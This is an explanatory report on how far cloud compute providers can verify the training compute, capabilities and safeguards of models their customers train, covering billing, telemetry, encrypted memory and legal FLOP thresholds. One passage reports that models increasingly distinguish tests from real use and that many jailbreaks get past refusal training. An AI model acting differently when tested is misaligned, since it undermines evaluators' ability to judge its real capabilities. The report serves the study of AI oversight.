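# Whether cloud compute providers can monitor or verify the capabilities and safeguards of models their customers train

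## How models are trained on rented computers, and why regulators turn to the provider

A compute provider is a company that gives others access to computers that can train or run AI models. "Compute" means the processing work that computers do, or their capacity to do it. Some of the best-known developers, the organisations that train models, own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Governments that want to know about powerful models have therefore turned to providers as well as developers for information, though it is less clear how much providers can tell them.

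Suppose a company rents 30,000 AI chips for three months, and when the lease ends, a government asks the cloud provider what model the company trained, what it can do and what keeps it safe. The provider has a contract, invoices and some measurements from a building that drew a great deal of power for ninety days. Some real leases are larger. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, wrote that the Chinese company Tencent was reportedly renting 100,000 AI chips in Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia for about $7 billion over five years, and that neither company had said which chips. Oracle obviously knows which chips they are, but it does not learn what Tencent computes on them merely by owning them.

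### What happens on the rented machines

AI models are trained on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic these models use. The common types are GPUs (graphics processing units), made mainly by Nvidia, and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Training a large model on a single accelerator would take far too long, so providers connect thousands of them over a fast network to form a cluster that can work on one task. A workload is any computing task the customer runs on the cluster, whether it is training a model, serving one to users or something unrelated to AI.

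Training is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with decimal points, such as 3.14, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, can on paper perform 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this figure as its benchmark. Thirty thousand H100s running continuously at that speed for ninety days would perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No real training run keeps every chip that busy, and the true total might well be less than half of that. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's model Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The tenant in the example could therefore have trained a very large model if it had used all the machines for a single run.

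A customer that uses a big cluster for three months may have trained one giant model, dozens of middling ones, or none at all. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs of that size in the same period.

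Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The training procedure repeatedly gives the model an example, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the main stages. Pre-training is the first and longest. The model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, for instance through further training on chosen examples, or through rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. It needs less computation and more human labour than pre-training, but accounts for a growing share of recent improvement.

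Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, as when somebody asks a chatbot to plan a trip. It uses the same kinds of accelerators as training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A provider that sees busy accelerators therefore cannot assume that the customer is making a new model.

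### Capabilities, training practices and safeguards

A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone tests it well, including dangerous tasks. A careless test can miss some of them. Even careful testers have trouble, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues note. In 2025 several companies had their new models' weights and the staff to test them, but still could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, so they added safeguards.

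A training practice is part of how a developer made a model, such as the data it used, the objectives it trained towards or the order of the steps. Knowing a model's capabilities is not enough to tell how it was trained. A developer may reach a given level in mathematics through long training of its own or through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The two methods can leave very different traces on a provider's machines.

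A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm from a model. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by removing hazardous material from the training data, or by training the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep refusing under pressure. These measures help, but some users can still get around them; Bengio and colleagues cite a project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers therefore also add filters and monitors that block harmful inputs and outputs or flag suspicious users. This software is separate from the weights, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model without it.

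Developers therefore need to protect the weights with guarded premises, encryption and limits on who may copy the file. When a developer rents its computers, the provider handles part of this protection because the file is stored on the provider's machines. The remaining kind of safeguard is the developer's internal controls over its staff and decisions, such as who may start a training run, who approves a release and which test results would halt one. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

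If a government used a form to ask only whether a model "has safeguards," a developer with any one of the four could truthfully answer yes. A provider is also more involved in some of these safeguards than in others. It helps run the security controls that protect the weights, but it takes no part in the developer's decision to release the model.

### The case for asking the provider

The case for involving providers starts with hardware, because compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, give four reasons for this. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide. Chips are physical goods, so a government or a seller can withhold them, whereas restricting access to data or algorithms is much more difficult. People can count chips and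 measure their speed. And few companies make the chips or run the data centres that house them. Ownership has since become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a regulator can reach most of the hardware through a few companies.

These companies also already have a commercial relationship with the customer. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives an idea of the sums, and providers know who their customers are before signing contracts of that size. Providers bill for accelerators by the hour, and Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can convert chip-hours into total operations without looking at the customer's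 code or data. They also argue that a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time, while a country cannot recall a chip it has exported.

Governments depend heavily on what developers report about themselves, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worry that developers have growing reasons to obscure the results. With a provider's records, the government could check the developer's account. Similar reasoning lay behind US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, which gave providers the role of reporting large training runs by foreign customers.

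However, the provider is not always independent of the developer. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI get their compute from their own parent companies, according to Epoch AI. Heim, Fist and colleagues would apply the same duties to such internal use, which would close a loophole but not make the provider independent. The hardware argument is also weaker for small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, surpassed human performance with fewer than 10²³ operations, at least 5,000 times fewer than Grok 4 took. A harmful model of that size would not stand out among the many harmless ones. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield acknowledge this limit. They also warn that intrusive monitoring could leak commercial secrets or serve an authoritarian government, and they would confine it to the largest users.

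### Four roles, and how far a provider resembles a bank

Heim, Fist and colleagues sort what providers might do into four roles. Their judgements of feasibility date from March 2024.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect premises, machines and networks, and so help to keep weights and data from thieves | Feasible against opportunistic attackers if the customer does its part; not against persistent experts with ample resources |
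| Record keeper | Collect and keep high-level information on customers and their use of the machines | Highly feasible; providers already do much of it |
| Verifier | Check who the customer is, and whether its account of its work fits what the provider can observe | Depends on what the provider has to check |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off access for customers who break the rules | Highly feasible for a whole account; not for one particular model unless the provider sees code or data |

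Reporting to a government is a separate step from all of these. A provider may keep records for years and hand them over only on a lawful demand, or a rule may require it to report every large training run.

Most of the difficulty lies in the role of verifier, which includes some tasks that are much harder than others. The easier tasks include checking a customer's identity and compute accounting, which means estimating how many operations the customer's work used. They also include workload classification, which means inferring the kind of work, such as training or inference, from measurements of the machines without reading code or data. Heim and colleagues considered all of these feasible or likely feasible for large customers. They concluded that a provider could not verify more detailed properties, such as which data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety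 test, without directly observing the customer's code or data. Future techniques might, however, let customers prove such facts while keeping the rest secret.

One of their examples shows what the easier checks can establish. A developer tells its provider that it trained several small models, which a rule exempts, rather than one large model, which the rule covers. The provider compares this account with the usage it recorded and flags any inconsistency. This check is useful, but usage that fits the account shows only that the account could be true, and it doesn't show what any of the small models can do.

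Much of this is modelled on banking. Egan and Heim propose that compute providers adopt banks' know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is and who owns or controls it. As they summarise US law, banks must identify their customers and the people behind them, assess the risk, scrutinise riskier customers more closely, monitor customers continuously and report suspicious activity. Banks must also report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then brought a sharp rise in reports. Compliance cost US financial institutions about $40.7 billion in 2022. Providers able to host the largest training runs are far fewer than banks, so a scheme for them should cost much less.

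The comparison with banks holds up well for identity and quantity. A bank can report a large deposit without investigating because its ledger already records the amount, the date and the account holder, and a provider's records show chip-hours in the same way. But a bank sees the transaction it reports, whereas a provider normally does not see the work its customers run. Egan and Heim concede that a customer's statement about its plans "can be difficult to verify in practice", and that some providers sell confidential computing, which runs the work in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read. A bank's safe-deposit boxes might be a closer comparison. The bank knows who rents a box, how large it is and how often the customer comes to open it, but not what is inside, and many customers chose the bank for that privacy.

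The government's request in the example therefore breaks up into six questions, which run from facts in the provider's own books to facts about the customer's model:

1. Who is the customer, and who owns or controls it?
2. How much compute did it use?
3. What kind of work was it?
4. What can the resulting model do?
5. How did the developer train it?
6. What safeguards does it have, and of which kind?

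## What a provider's systems record about a customer's work

A provider can answer the government's six questions only from information it holds or could gather. Heim and colleagues sort that information into five categories: details about the customer, billing data, measurements of a whole cluster, measurements of single machines, and the customer's own code and data. They drew on public documents and the privacy policies of six companies, including Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave and AWS (Amazon's cloud business). They also held six interviews with large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Six interviews are weak evidence about a whole industry, but newer documents from providers mostly agree with the result. The main complication is that providers differ in what customer code and data they can read.

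### Identity and billing

A new customer gives the provider names, email addresses, phone numbers and payment details, and sometimes identity documents and tax numbers. The provider's systems also log the time, network address and device type of sign-ins. Providers already collect this information because they need it to send bills, catch fraud and comply with financial law.

These details are only moderately trustworthy because customers can falsify many of them. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers copy the extra scrutiny banks give to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners. This seems quite practical for the few customers who rent tens of thousands of GPUs, though it would be excessive for a student renting one.

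Resale also makes it harder to identify the developer. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) looked up who owned the network addresses of the machines they tested for *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, a survey of companies that rent out GPUs. At a number of smaller providers, the addresses belonged to Oracle, CoreWeave or AWS. The company that owns the hardware may therefore list a reseller as its customer, while the developer's name appears only in the reseller's records.

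Billing data record which hardware a customer requested and how long the customer had it. Providers charge for some machines by the second or the hour and reserve others for days or months. They also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and some charge for it. Heim and colleagues judge these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, which makes them the most reliable of the five categories. The provider generates them, and both sides have money at stake if they are wrong. The records are enough to set an upper limit on the customer's total operations, but they don't show how much of a reserved cluster was used, because the invoice is the same even if the chips sat idle.

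### Measurements of clusters and machines

Telemetry means measurements that machines report about themselves. For a cluster, it includes power draw and the traffic between machines. Providers already collect both to keep the service running, since one failing cable can stall a job that uses thousands of chips. Some of this information also reaches governments. An EU directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed equipment to report their energy use and data traffic, but only for the site as a whole.

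A provider's network records can show when a customer's chips computed and when they exchanged results. According to *LLMPrism* (2025), a paper on diagnosing slow training jobs, most companies that run training platforms already copy traffic information at their network switches. *LLMPrism* uses this information to reconstruct a timeline of the training job without looking inside the customer's software. The timeline does not reveal the training data or the model's purpose, so the paper's description of turning a black box into a white one would overstate what a regulator could learn.

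Measurements from single machines are even more detailed, and include how busy an accelerator's cores are and how quickly data moves in and out of its memory. When Heim and colleagues wrote, existing tools could collect these measurements, and some providers collected them. Their interviewees said providers often used cluster and machine data to understand customers' workloads and tune their services.

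The practice has probably spread since then, because customers want it. Nanos and colleagues rated 84 providers and expected them to offer readings of GPU activity, estimated operations per second, memory errors, power draw, temperatures and network throughput. Prime Intellect's *Cluster Monitoring Dashboard* describes monitoring of GPUs, machines and networks that follows this standard and requires no setup. Reliability guarantees also give providers a reason to monitor. In Nvidia's newer rack-sized systems, a single faulty part can put 72 GPUs out of service, yet CoreWeave and Oracle have begun to guarantee 99% uptime for racks. Nanos and colleagues doubt that any provider could meet such a guarantee without investing heavily in automatic checks.

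A provider may not keep a copy of the readings on a customer's dashboard. That depends on how it has built the service and what its terms allow. Nvidia recommends separate tools for monitoring the chassis, the GPUs, the network and the job queue, and some of these depend on the customer more than others. A controller on the circuit board can report power and temperature whatever operating system the customer runs, but detailed GPU readings usually come from software running on the machine. For clusters in its SageMaker HyperPod service, for example, AWS supplies a set-up script that installs this software on each compute node. AWS's *Exported metrics reference* lists the resulting readings, which include GPU utilisation, power, temperature and memory use.

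Customers can influence telemetry by changing how they run their work, but Heim and colleagues expect that doing this to alter the readings would usually reduce performance. They also warn that very detailed readings could reveal something about the customer's data, even if nobody opens a file. One example is data from on-chip counters that record the number of operations done in each number format. These counters would measure computation directly, but providers don't usually collect them for individual customers, and Heim and colleagues would want the terms of service to disclose clearly that they are collected.

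### The customer's code and data

The last category, which a regulator would most like to know about, includes the training program, the dataset and the hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as how strongly each example adjusts the weights). According to Heim and colleagues, providers by design do not normally keep or inspect any of this. The usual exceptions are when the customer agrees, the provider must step in to keep the cluster working, or the law requires it.

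*Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (Canini, Benson and colleagues, 2025), which has two co-authors at Microsoft, says that providers lack the details of customers' work that they would need to run it efficiently. It proposes an interface through which customers would declare details such as their communication patterns and how often they want to save their progress, while the provider would share more about its network. The potential gains are considerable. In one earlier project the paper cites, better coordination made communication between chips 2.4 times faster. The proposal is evidence that providers lack these details, since they would have little need for it if they could already read them. If customers did adopt it, providers would learn more about training for commercial reasons, although only as much as customers chose to declare.

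A record may be missing because nobody gathers it, because the provider has promised not to look, or because the provider has no means of looking, and each reason calls for a different policy remedy. Per-customer counts of operations by number format are missing mostly because nobody gathers them, and a provider could start collecting them by changing its software and its terms. If a provider has promised not to look at files it could technically decrypt, a change of contract or a legal order might open those files to it. If a provider has removed its own access, a new rule would achieve nothing until engineers rebuilt the machines or the customer cooperated.

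### How the view changes with the service

How much the provider's systems handle depends heavily on what the customer has rented.

| Service | What the provider's systems handle | What normally stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Bare machines | Identity, billing, power, network traffic | Detailed accelerator readings, unless the customer allows the software; code and data |
| Virtual machines | The same, plus readings from the layer that runs the virtual machines | Code and data, though some providers can scan memory |
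| Managed training | The same, plus job requests, software packages and the movement of datasets and saved models | The content of those files, where contracts or the customer's keys protect it |
| Fine-tuning through the provider's interface | The original model, the customer's examples, the settings and usually the resulting weights | What the customer did beforehand and plans to do with the result |
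| Confidential computing | Identity, billing, power, the volume of traffic | Everything in protected memory |

On a bare-metal machine, the customer controls all the software, so the provider has difficulty collecting readings from inside, though it still controls the network. Nanos and colleagues say CoreWeave and Oracle champion this arrangement, which requires them to move networking, storage and security onto a separate processor in each machine. The provider therefore keeps some control of the hardware even after handing over the operating system.

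A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a physical one. Software called the hypervisor creates each virtual machine and isolates it from others on the same hardware. Nebius and Crusoe rent out virtual machines for AI work. Because the hypervisor runs beneath the customer's operating system, it can in principle observe the virtual machine from outside. Whether it can read the virtual machine's memory depends on the provider's design.

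With managed training, the customer submits a job and the provider's platform runs it. *L4* (2025), which presents an automated method for diagnosing failed jobs from their logs, describes one company's platform. It handles hundreds of training jobs a day, and the paper likens it to Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI. The platform allocates machines, installs the software package and libraries the customer has specified, loads the dataset and any existing model from storage, and saves copies of the model during training. The operator of such a platform is therefore much more involved in the customer's work than a provider that only rents out machines, but its software can load a dataset without anyone at the company learning what is in it.

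Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A customer who does this through a provider's interface uploads the examples, and the provider trains a model it already hosts. The provider then holds nearly everything it would need to examine the result, and the main obstacle is its own privacy terms. But renting out a cluster is a different business, and Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. The tenant with 30,000 chips is unlikely to work this way, because a developer training a very large model of its own will usually want full control of the machines. Providers therefore probably have the least information about the training runs that most concern governments.

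### Customer-held keys and protected memory

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Google encrypts all stored customer content by default, and AWS has done so for new files in its main storage service since January 2023 (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). This protects the data if a disk is stolen, but a provider that manages the key can still decrypt it. Microsoft and AWS also let customers control their own keys, which prevents the provider from reading the stored data.

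A chip cannot train a model on encrypted data, however, so the data must be readable while the job runs. Confidential computing protects the data during that stage by keeping it in protected memory. Heim and colleagues list Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from Intel and AMD among the chips that support this. The same hardware can also sign statements about the software it is running, which may let customers prove facts about their work.

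AWS uses the term "confidential computing" more broadly, describing it as "always on" for any machine based on its Nitro System, the hardware and minimal hypervisor beneath its modern rented machines. Customers don't have to change their code to get it. According to AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators*, no person or system at the company has any way to log in to these hosts or read a customer's memory or encrypted disks. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying that this protection covers its P4 and P5 GPU machines and those with Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Slides by AWS (2026) add that the service terms contain the same restrictions, so they are contractual as well as technical.

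These are AWS's claims about its own product, but they have some outside support. AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design, and NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine the claims. This was a review of the design, not an inspection of every machine. The claims are also more credible because AWS admits a drawback. It says its engineers occasionally cannot debug a fault where it occurs and have to reproduce it with the customer's help.

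The restriction also varies within the company. AWS names several services, including the one that rents out machines, in which its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data. For its systems in general, the restriction is looser, and AWS says it limits staff access to what a task requires and logs and audits that access. SageMaker is not among the named services, although the list is incomplete. So two AWS customers training similar models may have different protection, with AWS staff technically unable to reach one customer's data but allowed limited, monitored access to the other's.

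Customer-held encryption keys and protected memory prevent a provider from reading a customer's code and data, which providers seldom inspected anyway. The provider still has most of its other records.

### Scanning for cryptocurrency miners

Google offers a service that reads the memory of customers' cloud machines to detect cryptocurrency mining, which means running calculations to earn digital coins. Intruders who break into cloud accounts often use them for mining. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* cites a company report in which 86% of compromised cloud machines were mining. The victim pays for the computing time, so customers generally want the provider to find the miners.

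The scanner works from Google's hypervisor, outside the virtual machine. According to Google Cloud, it scans a machine's memory just after the machine starts and every 30 minutes after that, without pausing the machine or installing anything on it. It collects the names of running programs, how much processor time each uses, hardware counter readings and information about the machine code. It also computes hashes, or short fingerprints, of memory pages. It compares these with the fingerprints of known mining programs and with patterns typical of them, such as fixed numbers in the mining calculation. Automated systems do the analysis, and Google says they examine only what they need to detect threats.

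A provider can inspect the contents of running virtual machines at scale and with little overhead if it has built a hypervisor that allows this. This qualifies the view that providers cannot access customers' code and data. AWS says its hypervisor has no such mechanism, so two of the largest providers have designed their hypervisors differently in this respect.

The scanner cannot scan Google's Confidential VMs, because their memory is encrypted. Its separate search for malware on disks does not cover disks that customers have encrypted with keys they supply or manage. Customers can also switch the service off. The Record reported at the service's launch that Google had left it off by default to avoid false alarms, but Google now turns it on automatically for subscribers to the premium tier of its security product. Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*,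 a related scheme for customers affected by undetected miners, also excludes confidential machines. Many customers choose these options for ordinary privacy reasons, so a missing scan is not evidence of wrongdoing.

A similar scanner might not be able to identify dangerous AI models. Miners are comparatively easy to find because many of them run known programs and the calculation contains recognisable constants, whereas a developer's training code is usually private and changes often. Even a perfect match might not show whether a model is dangerous, since the same program can train a harmless model on one dataset and a harmful one on another. Developers also have less reason to accept scanning than a customer with an intruder on its machines, because they gain nothing obvious from having their provider search their machines' memory for a regulator.

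### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military customer

In 2025 Microsoft investigated whether Israel's Ministry of Defense was breaking the company's terms of service, and did so without reading the ministry's files. In May, after press reports about the use of its products in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm had found no evidence of a breach. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, and that it could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other providers supported.

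On 6 August, *The Guardian* reported that a military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a second review nine days later, calling the new allegations "additional and precise". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which had technical help from an independent consultancy.

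In September, the company's president, Brad Smith, reported the findings so far in a message to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He said the reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The company did not access the ministry's content at any point. The records still supported parts of the newspaper's account, with evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions and the storage and AI services attached to them.

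Both reviews relied largely on Microsoft's own documents and staff, but only the later one found a problem, probably because the newspaper had told the reviewers what to look for. A large amount of storage in one country would not seem suspicious without an allegation that it held intercepted calls. Smith acknowledged that the reporting drew on sources outside Microsoft who had information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The obstacle Smith describes is a promise to customers, whereas AWS claims to have built a technical barrier.

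Similarly, if a whistle-blower alleged that an AI developer had carried out an undeclared training run at a particular site in a particular month, the provider could check the allegation against its billing records and telemetry. The provider would be much less likely to suspect such a run without a tip.

Acting on the findings was also difficult. According to an Associated Press (AP) report carried by SecurityWeek, Microsoft would not say how it would keep the military from moving the work to any of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. An Israeli security official told the AP that the decision would not damage the military's operational capabilities. Fialkov (2026), in *Following the IDF Surveillance Storm*, reported in Hebrew for an Israeli technology site that by June 2026 the outside investigation had ended and Microsoft was tightening its oversight of defence contracts.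 Adelson (2026), in *After the Storm around the IDF and 8200*, also in Hebrew, lists stricter human-rights controls, closer checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns. Employees who work with a customer may know things about its projects that billing records do not show.

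## Measuring how much compute a customer used

A provider that cannot read a customer's code can still estimate how many operations the customer's machines performed. Heim and colleagues describe a theoretical method, based on the hardware the customer rented and the length of the rental, and an empirical method, based on measurements of the machines as they ran. Both methods produce a total for a customer, but laws usually set their thresholds for single models, and this mismatch causes much of the difficulty in compute accounting.

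### The theoretical estimate

The theoretical method multiplies four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use

Utilisation here means the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give AI developers the same formula for estimating their own training compute. A cloud provider can take the number of chips and the time from its billing records and the peak speed from the manufacturer's specifications, but it has to assume a figure for utilisation unless it has measured it.

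A customer would need roughly 38,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold that Executive Order 14110 set. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training, and the European Commission uses this figure in a worked example. At 34% utilisation, the chip performs about 336 trillion operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, that comes to about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations per chip. Dividing 10²⁶ by this number gives the number of chips.

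Heim and colleagues give a much higher figure in a footnote, around 60,000 H100s for the same 90 days at the same 34%. The footnote does not state a peak speed. A figure of 60,000 would require a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second, or a utilisation of only 22%. At 989 trillion and 34%, 60,000 chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A regulator who used 60,000 as a rule of thumb would overlook a customer with 45,000 chips that could well have crossed the threshold.

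Newer chips lower the number further. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has a peak of roughly 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The same calculation gives 5.9 × 10²¹ operations per chip, so about 17,000 chips would be enough. A rule that counted chips regardless of type would therefore go out of date with each new generation.

### The empirical estimate

The empirical method uses evidence from the machines instead of an assumed utilisation. The most direct evidence would come from on-chip counters, whose readings providers seldom collect for individual customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. A provider could add up the readings from every chip a customer rented, without assuming anything about speed or waiting time. However, the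 provider may need a tool from the chip's manufacturer to read the counters, and engineers designed them for debugging rather than to resist tampering. Ansari therefore considers them useful for domestic regulation with cooperative providers, but weak evidence in a dispute between adversaries.

Chipmakers could build compute meters into their chips. One design that Ansari reviews would place 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each tracking an allowance of computation. The blocks would take up less than 1% of the area of an H100. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

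A simpler approach is to record how busy each chip was and multiply by its peak speed. On many monitoring dashboards, however, "utilisation" means the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. A chip can show nearly 100% on that measure while performing only a third of the operations it could, so a provider that used the dashboard figure would overestimate the total about threefold.

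A provider could also estimate compute from the amount of data moving between an accelerator and its memory. If it knew how many operations the customer's program performs for each byte fetched, it could multiply that ratio by the number of bytes moved. However, the ratio varies greatly between programs, and the provider normally cannot see which program is running. Traffic between machines is a poor measure of the number of operations, but it can show the provider which machines' operations to add together. Machines that exchange data intensively are probably working on the same task, and the provider can infer this without knowing what the task is.

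When a provider has no readings from inside the machines, as may happen with a bare-metal rental, it can estimate compute from electricity use, since a working accelerator draws considerably more power than an idle one. Heim and colleagues note that power does not rise in simple proportion to performance, so the provider would have to calibrate its estimate for each type of device. Moving data also uses energy, and the meter does not separate that from the energy used for arithmetic. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, equivalent to a steady draw of 150 kilowatts. Converting that figure to FLOP would still require knowing the type of chip, the number format and how efficiently the software ran.

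None of these measurements is very informative alone, and Heim and colleagues recommend combining them. For example, a provider could use network traffic to identify the machines that worked together, billing records to count the hours, and a calibrated power reading to estimate utilisation.

### Why the total is an upper limit for any one model

If a provider sets utilisation at 100%, the formula gives the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed on those machines, and therefore the maximum it could have used on any single model there. An empirical total is lower and more accurate, but it is still an upper limit for a single model, because the provider does not know which operations contributed to which model.

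If the provider assumes a utilisation of 34%, its estimate is a best guess rather than an upper limit, and will be too low if the customer ran its chips more efficiently. An estimate from power draw can also be too low. A regulator that wants an upper limit has to leave out the utilisation assumption or add a margin for error.

A provider can rule out many customers if it has a true upper limit on the compute they used. Suppose a customer rented 5,000 H100s for 90 days. Even running nonstop at their 8-bit peak, which is twice as fast as their 16-bit peak, those chips would have performed only 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the customer could not have trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on them. Heim and colleagues expect that only a small number of customers at any provider have access to enough hardware for a run of that size, so a provider could rule out nearly all its customers using billing data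 alone.

It is much harder to establish that a customer did cross the threshold. The tenant with 30,000 H100s for 90 days is an awkward case:

| Utilisation | Total if all the work used 16-bit numbers | Total if all the work used 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 34% | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |

With 16-bit numbers, the tenant passes the 10²⁶ threshold at about 43% utilisation. Heim and colleagues assume 34%, which puts the tenant below the threshold, while the European Commission's worked examples assume 50%, which would put it above. Both assumptions are reasonable, so a provider that had to report on this tenant without measuring utilisation would in effect decide whether the tenant passed the threshold by choosing which figure to assume.

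The estimate depends just as much on the number format, which the provider cannot determine from an invoice. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so a developer that moves part of its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can perform more operations in the same rental. When training mixes formats, as it often does, the true figure lies between the two columns.

The provider's total also includes work that added nothing to the final model. When a machine fails during training, the customer goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since then. The customer may also abandon a whole run because the results are poor. Experiments and any inference the customer ran on the same chips count toward the total too.

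Any remaining compute may have gone into one model or several. At 34% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, the tenant's 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations would be enough for one very large model, ten models of 7.8 × 10²⁴ each, or nearly 800 models of 10²³, and the bill would be the same in each case. A rule that counts capacity instead can avoid some of these difficulties, but it does not measure how much compute went into a model. Executive Order 14110 also counted capacity when it required companies to report fast-networked clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

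### What a legal threshold counts

Even a perfect count of a customer's operations would not give the figure that the law requires. This is clearest in the European Union, where the Commission has specified in some detail which operations count. The developer, not the cloud company, usually has to do the counting, because the EU's AI Act gives that duty to the "provider", its term for a company that places a model on the market.

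The EU rules use two thresholds. A model that can generate language, images or audio and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train normally counts as a general-purpose model. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) described this criterion as still current in July 2026. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has capabilities high enough to pose a systemic risk, and the developer takes on further duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the earlier H100 assumptions, a customer could reach 10²³ FLOP in 90 days with 38 chips, or 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time with about 3,800.

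The Commission applies a different count to each threshold. For 10²³, a developer includes only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's weights. For 10²⁵, it adds up the "cumulative" compute, which as a general rule means everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes post-training, and it includes the generation of synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model has produced. The main inclusions and exclusions are as follows:

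| Operations | Counted towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access, including examples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Earlier training of existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the finished model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | No |
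| Exploratory research, and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores outputs during post-training | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Many of these distinctions depend on what the developer did with the results. A developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten must count the operations behind all 100, but it need not count any of them if it abandons the experiment. The provider records the same chip-hours in both cases. It also cannot easily tell from its records whether the developer has published the data.

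The Commission's count excludes calculations that chips repeat to save memory, but a hardware counter would include them. During training, a chip can either store its intermediate results or discard them and calculate them again later. In a standard language model, the forward pass, in which the model processes an example, takes about a third of the operations in a training step. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes the rest. Recalculating the entire forward pass would therefore add about a third to the operations the chips perform.

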